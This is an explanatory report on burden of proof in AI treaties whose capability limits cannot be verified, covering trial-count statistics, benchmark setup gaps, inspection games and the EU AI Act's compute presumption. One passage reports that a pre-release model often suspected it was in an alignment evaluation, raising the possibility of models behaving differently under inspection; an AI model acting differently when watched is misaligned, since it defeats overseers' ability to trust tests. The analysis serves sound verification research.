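# Burden of proof in AI treaties when a capability limit cannot be verified

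## Why a state cannot prove that its AI lacks a capability

A capability limit in an AI treaty is a rule that no AI system may exceed a stated level of ability. States might want such a limit on carrying out cyberattacks without human help, designing biological weapons, or doing the research that produces the next generation of AI. Suppose two states agree on a limit, and one reports that its best model is below it. The other sends experts to test the model. If the model exceeds the limit during the test, the experts have shown that the report was false. If it doesn't, they have learned much less, because the model might still be able to exceed the limit with the right instructions, tools or time to reason.

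When the evidence does not settle a question, courts apply a rule on the burden of proof, which determines in advance which party loses. A treaty with a capability limit needs such a rule more than most agreements do, because the evidence will usually be inconclusive for any model near the limit.

### Lower and upper bounds

A model's capability ceiling is the most it can do when used as well as possible. Testers cannot observe this ceiling directly and can only put bounds on it. A test score is a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least that well. The inspecting party (the state or body that judges compliance) can therefore prove a violation with a score above the limit. To prove compliance, the inspected state needs an upper bound below the limit, meaning a level the model has been shown unable to exceed, and test scores alone cannot provide one.

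In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It reached that score only in a special test setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). An inspector who had only the standard setup would have recorded an accurate score that was about 30 points below what the model could do.

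The two setups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 on an earlier model, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

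| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard column the score rises by 16 points, then by less than five, then by about three. The setup caused this flattening, but someone who saw only that column could reasonably have concluded that the model was levelling off somewhere in the sixties, and might have offered that as evidence of an upper bound. They would not have spotted the mistake from the amount spent either, because the maximum-effort run in the standard setup cost more (about $26,000) than the 99.9% run in the adapted one (about $19,000).

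Developers can misjudge their own models in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at first puzzled the company's staff. In one of the benchmark's games, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were compressed. A state could therefore declare in good faith that its model is below a limit and be wrong, so anyone who later finds the declaration false would still have to determine whether it was an error or a lie.

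The gap between a model's score on a routine test and its ceiling may be smaller or larger for other tasks, such as weapons design, than for puzzle games. But for any of these tasks, no one can tell from a score of 62.7% alone whether the ceiling is 65% or 100%.

### What a run of failures can establish

Repetition does yield an upper bound of a limited sort. Suppose that inspectors set a model the forbidden task *n* times and it fails every time. Let *p* be the model's true success rate in such trials. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

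(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a success, the true success rate may still be as high as 1%. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the inspectors need about 30,000 trials without a success.

Whether 1% is low depends on the task. A user who can recognise a success can keep trying, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker trying to break into a computer system knows at once whether an attempt worked, so a 1% success rate at that task is close to having the capability.

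The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the trials are independent, that the success rate is the same in each, and that the graders mark every result correctly. If inspectors write 30 tasks and run each ten times, they have 300 results, but if success depends mostly on the task, these are closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. The 95% confidence level means that a model with a true success rate of 1% or more would record no successes in 300 independent trials at most one time in twenty. The probability that a particular model's rate is under 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the inspecting party had reason to believe before the test.

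The most important assumption for a treaty is that the trials resemble the use the treaty covers. The rate *p* depends on the prompts, tools and level of effort as well as the model. If inspectors had run GPT-5.6 Sol 300 times in the leaderboard's setup on the game described above, and it had never finished the second level, they could have put its success rate in that setup below 1%. But they would have learned nothing about its success rate after two settings were changed.

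*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2026) gives a general statistical treatment of negative findings. A tester fixes a safety threshold *p*₀, counts *k* successes in *n* independent trials, and asks whether the true success rate can be concluded to be below *p*₀. The paper treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test, in which the tester assumes the rate is at or above the threshold and rejects that assumption only if the data would be improbable under it. The test therefore places the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent.

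For this test they derive exact conditions for finite samples, together with power curves, which give the chance that a test of a given size will clear a model that really is below the threshold. A compliant state would care about power because its model can fail the test even when its true success rate is below the threshold. Concluding with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1% takes 299 trials with no successes. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in those trials and so failing the test. A test that allows one success needs 473 trials.

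Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, in which the tester weighs the two hypotheses against each other after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. Checking many capabilities at once requires more trials for each, because every extra test is another chance of wrongly clearing a model. The simplest adjustment they give, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and the 1% threshold, it raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 528 for each capability.

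Applying these tools to published evaluation data showed that several widely cited negative findings were based on too few trials to reliably detect the capability at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Testers can fix this by running more trials, but they cannot remove the dependence on the test setup, because nobody can sample from the set of all prompts, tools and methods that a capable user might think of.

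### Gaps that more trials do not close

Some models recognise when they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens the assumption that a model's behaviour under inspection is representative of its behaviour elsewhere, and every bound from repeated trials depends on that assumption. The figure is not evidence that the model concealed a skill, because an alignment evaluation looks at how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

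Models can also become more capable after they are inspected. A developer can train a model further, connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer, and users can find better ways to work with an unchanged model. A clean result, meaning a test or inspection that finds no sign of violation, therefore shows only what testers could get a model to do on a certain date. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concludes that verification must be continuous rather than a one-off certificate. Dong adds that past arms control inspections offer only limited guidance because AI models are opaque and change quickly.

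A state may also have models that the inspector never sees. Even a perfect test of the model it presents as its best would not rule out a better one.

### The asymmetry of negative claims

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats this as a case of a general asymmetry in verification. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as a state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. A state that lacks the capability has no comparable demonstration to offer, so the inspecting party may need a large amount of evidence of several different kinds before it can be confident that the capability is absent.

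On their account, the asymmetry is that a state can prove things about what it has declared more easily than about what it has not. In principle, an inspected state can open up a known facility, process or team's work to inspectors, but it has much more trouble showing that no other team exists. It can produce its laws, and even examples of their enforcement, without showing that no hidden action overrides them.

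Some negatives can still be proved. Harack and colleagues mention proof by exhaustion, which means checking every possibility. This works for a building with a known number of rooms, but not for a general-purpose model, because no one can list all the ways of using it. Even without such a proof, if many independent teams have tried hard to get a model to do something and none has come close, few people would insist on more evidence. The harder cases are models near enough to the limit that a better setup could carry them over it, and the gap of 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this range can be wide.

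Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors cope with the asymmetry. Inspectors base their work on declarations, which are limited in number and contain concrete, checkable claims. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies in those declarations, partly to deter states from leaving things out. Finally, they rely on the fact that inputs such as computing power are finite, so the more a state accounts for, the less remains for undeclared work. These practices leave less room for undeclared activity, but they do not establish an upper bound on what a declared model can do.

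Supplying evidence can also harm a state's security, because what would persuade an inspecting party is often what the state keeps secret for good military reasons, such as the location of its chips. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. A compliant state may therefore withhold evidence that would help its case, and to outsiders its refusal can look much like that of a state with something to hide.

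Harack and colleagues nonetheless judge that states could verify rules about the computations in data centres after five years of serious effort, though they cannot do so today. Such rules concern how developers build and run models, and Harack and colleagues prefer them because the early stages of production are easier to govern than the eventual effects. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms may rapidly increase what developers can get from a fixed amount of computing power. If so, a state could obey a rule on computing power and its AI could still come to exceed the capability ceiling that the rule was meant to enforce. Verifying inputs therefore helps to show whether a state's AI is below the ceiling, but some doubt will remain, and the treaty needs a provision for it.

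### Burden, standard and presumption

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is not enough, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The two are chosen separately, and changing either can change the outcome of a case while the facts stay the same. For example, if the inspected state bears the burden for the model that failed all 300 trials, it wins when it must show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is no higher than 1%, but loses when the rate must be no higher than 0.1%. If the inspecting party must instead show that the model exceeds the limit, that party loses under any serious standard, because the model never succeeded in the trials.

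States have not usually demanded certainty from verification. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. In testimony quoted by Harack and colleagues, he conceded that verification is never absolute but argued that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were effective enough. He was arguing about the standard of proof, which depended on how much harm an undetected violation could do.

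A presumption is a fact that a treaty treats as true once another fact has been established, unless someone rebuts it with evidence. A treaty might presume that any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power exceeds the capability limit. The inspecting party would then have to prove only the amount of computing power, and the inspected state would have to show that the model is within the limit. A presumption can also favour the inspected state, for example by treating it as compliant once it has filed a complete declaration. Negotiators who cannot agree on who should bear the burden of proof in general may still agree on a fact that would shift it.

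Three default rules cover most of what a treaty could do when the evidence on a capability limit runs out:

- The treaty presumes that a model has the capability, and the inspected state loses unless it shows that the model does not.
- The treaty accepts a declared limit, which is a state's own statement of what its systems, chips or training runs do not exceed, and gives other parties inspection rights with which to disprove it.
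- The treaty sets an uncertainty band around the limit, and the inspecting party does not treat a measurement within that band as a violation.

A treaty can combine them and apply different rules to different facts. For example, a state's count of its chips might be accepted until someone disproves it, while a very large training run might create a presumption against the state.

### The situation in late 2026

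As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. The most direct proposals for such limits come from the heads of AI companies. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI labs to agree on the limits and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Passing each threshold would require showing that enough safeguards are in place. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen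 to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin notes.

The proposal places a burden of proof on developers for a positive claim, that they have safeguards, which they can prove by producing them. It is harder for a lab to prove the earlier claim that it has not yet reached the threshold and so does not have to show safeguards.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers limiting the speed of AI development to halting it, which he still regards as infeasible and undesirable. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, and called this the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. His plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and names verifying compliance as a challenge. In November, in *We Must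 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A speed limit defined by capability would still be hard to verify, because measuring progress takes two measurements of capability and each gives only a lower bound. Evaluators inside a company can examine the training process as well as the finished model, which would help with models that the company might otherwise never show them, but a rival state might not admit such evaluators.

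Governments have set up contacts with each other about AI but have not agreed on limits. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House's official text described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council's an "AI Dialogue", and both scheduled the next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel is useful even without an agreement on what models may do, and it does not require either side to prove anything about a model.

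In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen that humans must remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. To verify the commitment, each government would have to convince the other that it has no system able to launch a major strike without human involvement.

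Dong's August article describes a disagreement that could stall negotiations over proof. Dong writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without outside verification. Dong proposes that scientists from both countries, Europe and Singapore jointly work out which capabilities to test and what evidence to require. For a treaty, this work would come before the choice of a default rule, because a state that has to prove its model lacks a capability will want a say in which test counts as proof.

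## How the costs of the two errors set the default

When the evidence can't settle whether a state has complied with a capability limit, the inspecting party can falsely accuse a compliant state or fail to act on a real violation. The default rule determines which of these errors the treaty risks. One way to choose the rule, taken from decision theory, is to weight the harm of each error by its probability.

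### The threshold for acting on suspicion

Let *v* be the inspecting party's probability that the state has violated the limit. Let C_F be the cost of a false accusation and C_M the cost of a missed violation. Accusing the state is a mistake only if it has complied, so the expected cost of accusing is (1 − *v*) × C_F. Staying silent is a mistake only if the state has cheated, so the expected cost of silence is *v* × C_M. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

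*v* × C_M > (1 − *v*) × C_F, or equivalently *v* > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

The inspecting party should act when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold *t*. If a missed violation and a false accusation are equally harmful, *t* is 50%. The threshold falls as a missed violation becomes more harmful relative to a false accusation.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, states the same rule using a value for each of four outcomes: accusing a violator, accusing a compliant state, missing a violator and leaving a compliant state alone. C_M is then the difference in value between missing a violator and accusing one, so it counts only the harm that an accusation would have prevented. That may be much less than the total harm if the state has already trained a forbidden model and hidden copies of it.

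The inspecting party also has a prior, which is the probability it assigns to a violation before the inspection. If the prior is above *t*, the party will act unless the evidence lowers the probability below *t*, so the inspected state bears the burden of proof. If the prior is below *t*, the inspecting party bears the burden. The farther the prior is from *t*, the higher the standard of proof.

### A worked example

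Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 5%. An inspection detects a violation with probability *d* = 0.6 and raises a false alarm against a compliant state with probability *f* = 0.1. False alarms might come from misread chip records or from measurement error near a numerical limit.

Out of 1,000 states like this one, 50 would be violators and 950 compliant. Inspections would raise alarms on 30 of the violators and 95 of the compliant states, so the chance of a violation after an alarm is 30 in 125, or 24%. The other 875 states would get clean results, and 20 of them would be violators, so the chance of a violation after a clean result is 2.3%.

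What the inspecting party should do with these figures depends on the costs:

| Evidence | Probability of a violation | C_M is 9 times C_F (*t* = 10%) | C_M is 99 times C_F (*t* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 5% | Leave alone | Treat as violator |
| Alarm | 24% | Treat as violator | Treat as violator |
| Clean result | 2.3% | Leave alone | Treat as violator |

With a threshold of 10%, the outcome depends on what the inspection finds, but with a threshold of 1%, no finding from this inspection could clear the state. The state is then under permanent suspicion, as Iraq arguably was before the 2003 invasion. The default switches when C_M is 19 times C_F, because *t* then equals the 5% prior.

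A single inspection could clear the state at the 1% threshold only if *d* were above about 0.83. Eliminating false alarms would barely help, because a clean result is reassuring mainly to the extent that a violator would have failed to get one. With *f* at zero, every alarm would prove a violation, but a clean result would still leave a 2.1% probability of violation.

Tests of AI capabilities are weak at detecting violations. If the inspectors' prompts and tools would catch only one violation in five, a clean result lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to about 4%. Repeating a test with the same blind spot would lower it little further.

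### How the inspected state responds

The example treats the 5% prior as a fixed fact about the state. But a state decides whether to cheat partly by looking at how the other side will react. Suppose that an accusation costs the state *P*, whether or not it is guilty, and that cheating gains it *G*. Suppose also that the inspecting party accuses it after every alarm and never otherwise. A compliant state then expects to lose *f* × *P*, and a cheating state expects to end up with *G* − *d* × *P*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

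(*d* − *f*) × *P* ≥ *G*.

In the example, *d* − *f* is 0.5, so the state must lose at least twice as much from an accusation as it would gain by cheating. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) made the point early in the history of arms control that detection alone is not enough to deter cheating. A potential violator must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain.

In this condition, *d* is the chance that the state is accused if it has cheated, and *f* is the chance that it is accused if it has complied. These equal the chances of an alarm only if the inspecting party accuses the state after every alarm and never without one. With a threshold of 1%, the party in the example would accuse the state even after a clean result. Both chances would then be 1 and their difference zero, so any gain from cheating would make it worthwhile. The same happens if the inspecting party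 never accuses the state.

A very low threshold, chosen in the belief that a missed violation would be terrible, can therefore defeat its own purpose by removing the incentive that kept violations rare. A state that expects punishment either way does better by cheating, so the 5% prior would no longer hold. O'Neill concludes that a treaty would collapse under a policy of always accusing. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, treats that policy as equivalent to having no treaty.

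Officials have sometimes judged verification by *d* alone. In 1979 US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which the intelligence community rated verification as "high confidence" if it had a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. As O'Neill points out, a government could get a perfect score on such a scale by always declaring a violation. The scale ignored false alarms, which matter as much as detections when a state decides whether to comply.

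The compliance condition rests on several assumptions, the first being that a cheating state keeps its gain even if it is caught. This is plausible for AI because a state caught with a forbidden model may keep a copy or at least still know how to build it. Weissenberger similarly assumes that a violator keeps some of the value of the violation even after a challenge. If a state lost the gain when caught, it would get *G* only when it escaped detection, and the condition would become (*d* − *f*) × *P* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *G*. The required penalty in the example would fall from 2 times *G* to 0.8 times *G*.

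The condition also assumes that an accusation hurts innocent and guilty states equally. In the model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a false alarm hurts the state less than being caught in a real violation does, which makes compliance more attractive. Finally, the state must know roughly what *d*, *f* and *P* are and believe that the inspecting party will do what it has said.

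Brams and Kilgour (2012), in *Inducible Games*, derive a more general condition, which allows any values for the four outcomes and includes both versions above as special cases. They apply it to Israel's threat at the time to attack Iran's nuclear facilities. If Iran preferred having neither weapons nor an attack to having both, a threat tied to accurate enough intelligence could induce it to hold back. With simple illustrative payoffs, the intelligence had to be right 75% of the time, or 97% if Iran's preference was slight. If Iran had the opposite preference, no level of accuracy would have been enough. The equivalent case for a capability limit is a state that gains more from the forbidden AI than it would lose from any accusation, and better tests won't make that state comply.

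### What inspection games add

Researchers call models of this kind inspection games. The first date from the early 1960s, when negotiators were deadlocked over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow each year. According to O'Neill, the game theorists Harold Kuhn, Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied how an inspector should use a limited quota when each inspection leaves fewer for later suspicious events. Many later models, including those by Steven Brams and Morton Davis in 1987, reduce the evidence to a single indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent".

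*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The tests of negative findings discussed earlier are also hypothesis tests, but they treat a model's success rate as fixed. An inspection game adds an opponent who chooses what to do in light of the test. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) therefore judges a test by how often it misses the violation it is worst at detecting. For any given rate of false alarms, the inspector picks the test that misses its hardest violation least often. An inspector of AI would likewise have to estimate *d* for a state that knows the test and has prepared for it, and this could be much lower than *d* for a careless violator.

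#### Where the prior comes from

In an inspection game, the players' strategies determine the prior probability of cheating. Avenhaus considers an inspector who chooses whether to inspect, where inspecting carries some risk of a false alarm. If the state were certain to comply, every alarm would be false, so the inspector could only lose by inspecting. The inspector would stop, and the state would start to cheat. If the penalty is large enough for inspections to deter, the state cheats some of the time in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

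In this report's notation, the odds of a violation in that equilibrium are (*f* × C_F)/(*d* × C_M). Using the example's figures, with C_M at 9 times C_F, the odds are 1 to 54, a probability of 1.8%. An alarm then raises the probability to exactly 10%, the threshold for acting. The state therefore cheats just often enough to make the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

The inspector can do better by committing to a policy in advance. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compare a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the inspector first announces a strategy and commits to it. In the first game, compliance is not certain in any of the three possible equilibria. In the second, the inspector can deter violations with certainty if its chance of detecting one exceeds a threshold.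 Avenhaus reaches a similar result when false alarms are included. The inspector announces the lowest false-alarm rate that makes cheating no better than complying, and in equilibrium the state complies.

This promise is hard to keep because, if the policy works, the inspector can be confident that any alarm is false but must punish the state anyway. O'Neill objects that a sensible government would not act against its own interests unless something forced it to, and therefore leaves such commitments out of the model. Brams and Kilgour rely on the inspector's reputation for keeping its word. A default rule written into a treaty might also make the promise credible, since the parties would have agreed on the consequences of an alarm before any of them knew who would face one. But it would work only if governments believed that the others would follow the rule even when an alarm seemed false.

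#### When better detection does not bring more compliance

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that an inspector uses verification technology less often as it improves. The compliance condition suggests why this can happen. Suppose a state loses four times as much from an accusation as it gains by cheating. If an inspection catches cheating with probability *d* = 0.6 and falsely accuses a compliant state with probability *f* = 0.1, the inspector has to inspect half the time to deter cheating. If *d* rises to 0.9, inspecting about 31% of the time is enough, so the inspector can inspect less while compliance stays the same.

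O'Neill gives an example in which a better test leads to more cheating. An observer sees an indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse. The other state decides whether to cheat, and the observer does not know exactly how much it would gain by doing so undetected. O'Neill solves for the equilibrium with an original indicator and with an improved one that makes fewer errors of both kinds:

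| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" when the state has cheated | 44% | 46% |
| Reads "guilty" when the state has complied | 20% | 10% |
| Probability that the state cheats | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Chance that a cheating state is accused | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| Chance that a compliant state is accused | 23.8% | 10.3% |

The false-accusation rate falls by more than half, but cheating becomes slightly more common. The threshold *t* helps explain why. The equilibrium figures imply that the observer considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a false accusation, which puts *t* at 1/11, or odds of 1 to 10. In equilibrium, an "innocent" reading leaves the observer exactly at that threshold, so it sometimes accuses even then.

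With the original indicator, 56% of cheaters and 80% of compliant states get an "innocent" reading, so that reading multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.7. For the odds to end at 1 to 10, they must start at 1 to 7, a 12.5% chance of a violation. With the improved indicator, the multiplier is 0.6, so the odds must start at 1 to 6, or 14.3%. The improved indicator's "innocent" reading is stronger evidence of compliance, so the state can cheat a little more often before the observer starts to distrust that reading.

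O'Neill describes the same effect as a change in the observer's behaviour. The improved indicator is especially useful to a cautious observer, whose chance of catching a cheater falls by about half a percentage point while the chance of a false accusation falls by 13.5 points. The other state anticipates this caution and is slightly more willing to cheat, but both sides still prefer the improved indicator.

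The result depends on how much a false accusation harms the inspected state. O'Neill's figures fit a state that loses nothing from a false accusation. Only the chance of being caught deters such a state, and that chance falls slightly. If an accusation hurt the state equally whether or not it was guilty, deterrence would depend instead on the gap between the accusation rates for guilty and innocent states. That gap widens from about 23 points to 36, so the same change in accusations would make compliance more attractive. For a capability treaty, a test with fewer false alarms is therefore most likely to improve compliance when false accusations do real damage.

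In a second example, O'Neill shows why doubt after an alarm need not mean that the verification system is poor. A much better indicator cuts the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%. Because cheating is then much less likely, an observer who sees a "guilty" reading is only 50% sure of a violation, down from 63% with the worse indicator. A government that judged the two systems by how certain it felt after an alarm would choose the worse one.

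#### States that inspections cannot influence

The threshold *t* takes the prior as given, whereas the compliance condition assumes that the state responds to incentives. Weissenberger combines the two by assuming that the inspecting party does not know which of three types of state it faces. One type always complies, another always violates, and a third prefers to violate but complies if the verification system gives it enough reason to.

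If the state is likely enough to be the third type, whose behaviour depends on the threshold, the inspecting party should set the threshold to deter violations, even if a different one would better fit its prior beliefs. If that type is unlikely, the threshold will deter little, and the party should set it from its priors and the costs of the two errors. When the state is probably one that always complies, the best policy can be close to no verification, because inspections then mostly produce false alarms.

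Governments negotiating an AI treaty may disagree about how a rival would behave under it. An official who thinks the rival will build the most capable AI it can under any agreement will see little value in deterrence and want a rule that limits the damage. One who thinks the rival would hold back if it trusted the inspections will care much more about protecting compliant states from accusation.

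### If nobody knows the prior or the costs

One objection is that none of these numbers is available. There is no record of past violations of AI capability limits from which to calculate a prior, and no one can reliably quantify the harm from a missed violation. Governments may choose numbers that support what they already wanted to do.

The history of arms control gives this objection some force. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not from seismology. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which opponents of an agreement could present every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

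The formula can show which disagreements about the cost ratio would change a decision, though it cannot settle them. With a prior of 5% and the inspection described above, the inspecting party should act on an alarm and accept a clean result whenever a missed violation is between about 3.2 and 43 times as costly as a false accusation. Two governments that put the ratio at 5 and at 40 would therefore respond to the inspection in the same way, so they don't need to resolve that disagreement before signing.

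Disagreements about the prior can be harmless too. With a threshold of 10%, governments with priors anywhere between about 1.8% and 20% will all follow the inspection's result. With a threshold of 1%, a much smaller difference is enough to divide them. After a clean result, a government that started at 5% still puts the probability of a violation at 2.3% and treats the state as a violator, while one that started at 2% ends at 0.9% and clears it. Both have reasoned correctly, so reviewing the findings again would not settle their disagreement, although a better inspection might.

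Experts from both sides can estimate *d* and *f* before a treaty exists by hiding known violations in trial inspections and counting how many the inspectors find. Daley recommends such joint testing, with agreed threat models, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. The prior and the costs are harder to estimate, because the prior depends partly on intelligence that governments will not share and the costs depend on what each government fears most.

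The objection is harder to answer when the costs are extreme. Someone who believes that a single undetected violation could lead to human extinction may put C_M at thousands of times C_F. The threshold is then so low that no realistic inspection could clear anyone, and the rule treats every state as a violator. But under the compliance condition, this policy gives states no reason to comply, so it cannot protect against the violation its supporters fear. Someone with this view has to find inspections that detect far more, make cheating less rewarding, or conclude that a treaty with the available inspections is not worth signing.

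The two errors may also harm different parties. An inspecting party that counts only its own losses will leave out much of the damage a false accusation does to the accused state, and will set *t* lower than it would if it counted everyone's losses. In a treaty with mutual inspections, each government has some reason to correct for this, because the threshold it demands for its rivals will also apply to itself.

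## Presuming the capability unless inability is shown

Under this rule, the inspected state loses unless it shows that its model lacks the forbidden capability. The European Union's AI Act contains such a presumption, but it applies to companies and has much milder consequences than a treaty might.

### The steps of the rule

1. Someone establishes the trigger fact, for example that a training run used more than a stated amount of computing power.
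2. The treaty presumes that the resulting model has the forbidden capability.
3. The inspected state may offer a rebuttal, which is evidence that the model lacks it.
4. A named body judges the rebuttal by a stated standard of proof.
5. If the rebuttal fails, consequences follow. They could be anything from extra monitoring to sanctions.

Negotiators will pick a trigger because it is easy to verify, so it will also catch models that are within the limit. Suppose that 5% of models exceed the limit, and that the trigger catches 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Only 32% of the models it catches would exceed the limit. The presumption would be wrong about the other 68%, and their owners could overcome it only by showing that their models lack the capability.

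The treaty also has to specify whether the presumption applies while the body deliberates. If it does, a slow decision hurts a compliant state. If it doesn't, a violator can delay the consequences by filing a weak rebuttal.

### The EU's compute presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, did not change that figure, which appears in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's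 *Article 51* page. The Commission can change it as algorithms and hardware improve.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers allocate computing power before a large training run starts, so they should estimate the total in advance, and a notification may be due before the model exists. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the provider.

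With its notification, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence against the presumption on the provider. It asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

The required strength of evidence is less clear. According to the guidelines, the Commission will look for sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Read literally, this wording would let a provider succeed by raising obvious doubt, without proving that the capabilities are absent. But Article 52 tells the Commission to reject unsubstantiated arguments where the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks, which is closer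 to a demand for proof. The choice between these readings could decide the case for a model near the frontier. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

A provider cannot rebut the presumption by adding safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks with safeguards in place, and the provider must keep managing those risks. A treaty that limits capability would need the same rule, because a state could remove a safeguard after the inspectors leave.

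The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the decision was based on misleading information, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. This provision for notifying again and reversing the decision would suit a treaty well, since a model's capabilities can grow after any test.

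Rebuttal is easier under the EU rule than it would be under a treaty with a fixed capability limit, because the EU rule defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A provider can argue that its model is well behind the leaders, and an unchanged model becomes easier to clear as the leaders improve. A state could not make this argument under a fixed limit, and its model's measured ability can only rise as users find better tools and prompts.

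No provider appears to have publicly announced a rebuttal by early December 2026. An accepted rebuttal could easily go unnoticed, because its effect would be to keep the model off the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish. Until someone wins a case, companies can't tell what evidence is enough, and the 10^25 figure works much like a simple training compute threshold for the duties.

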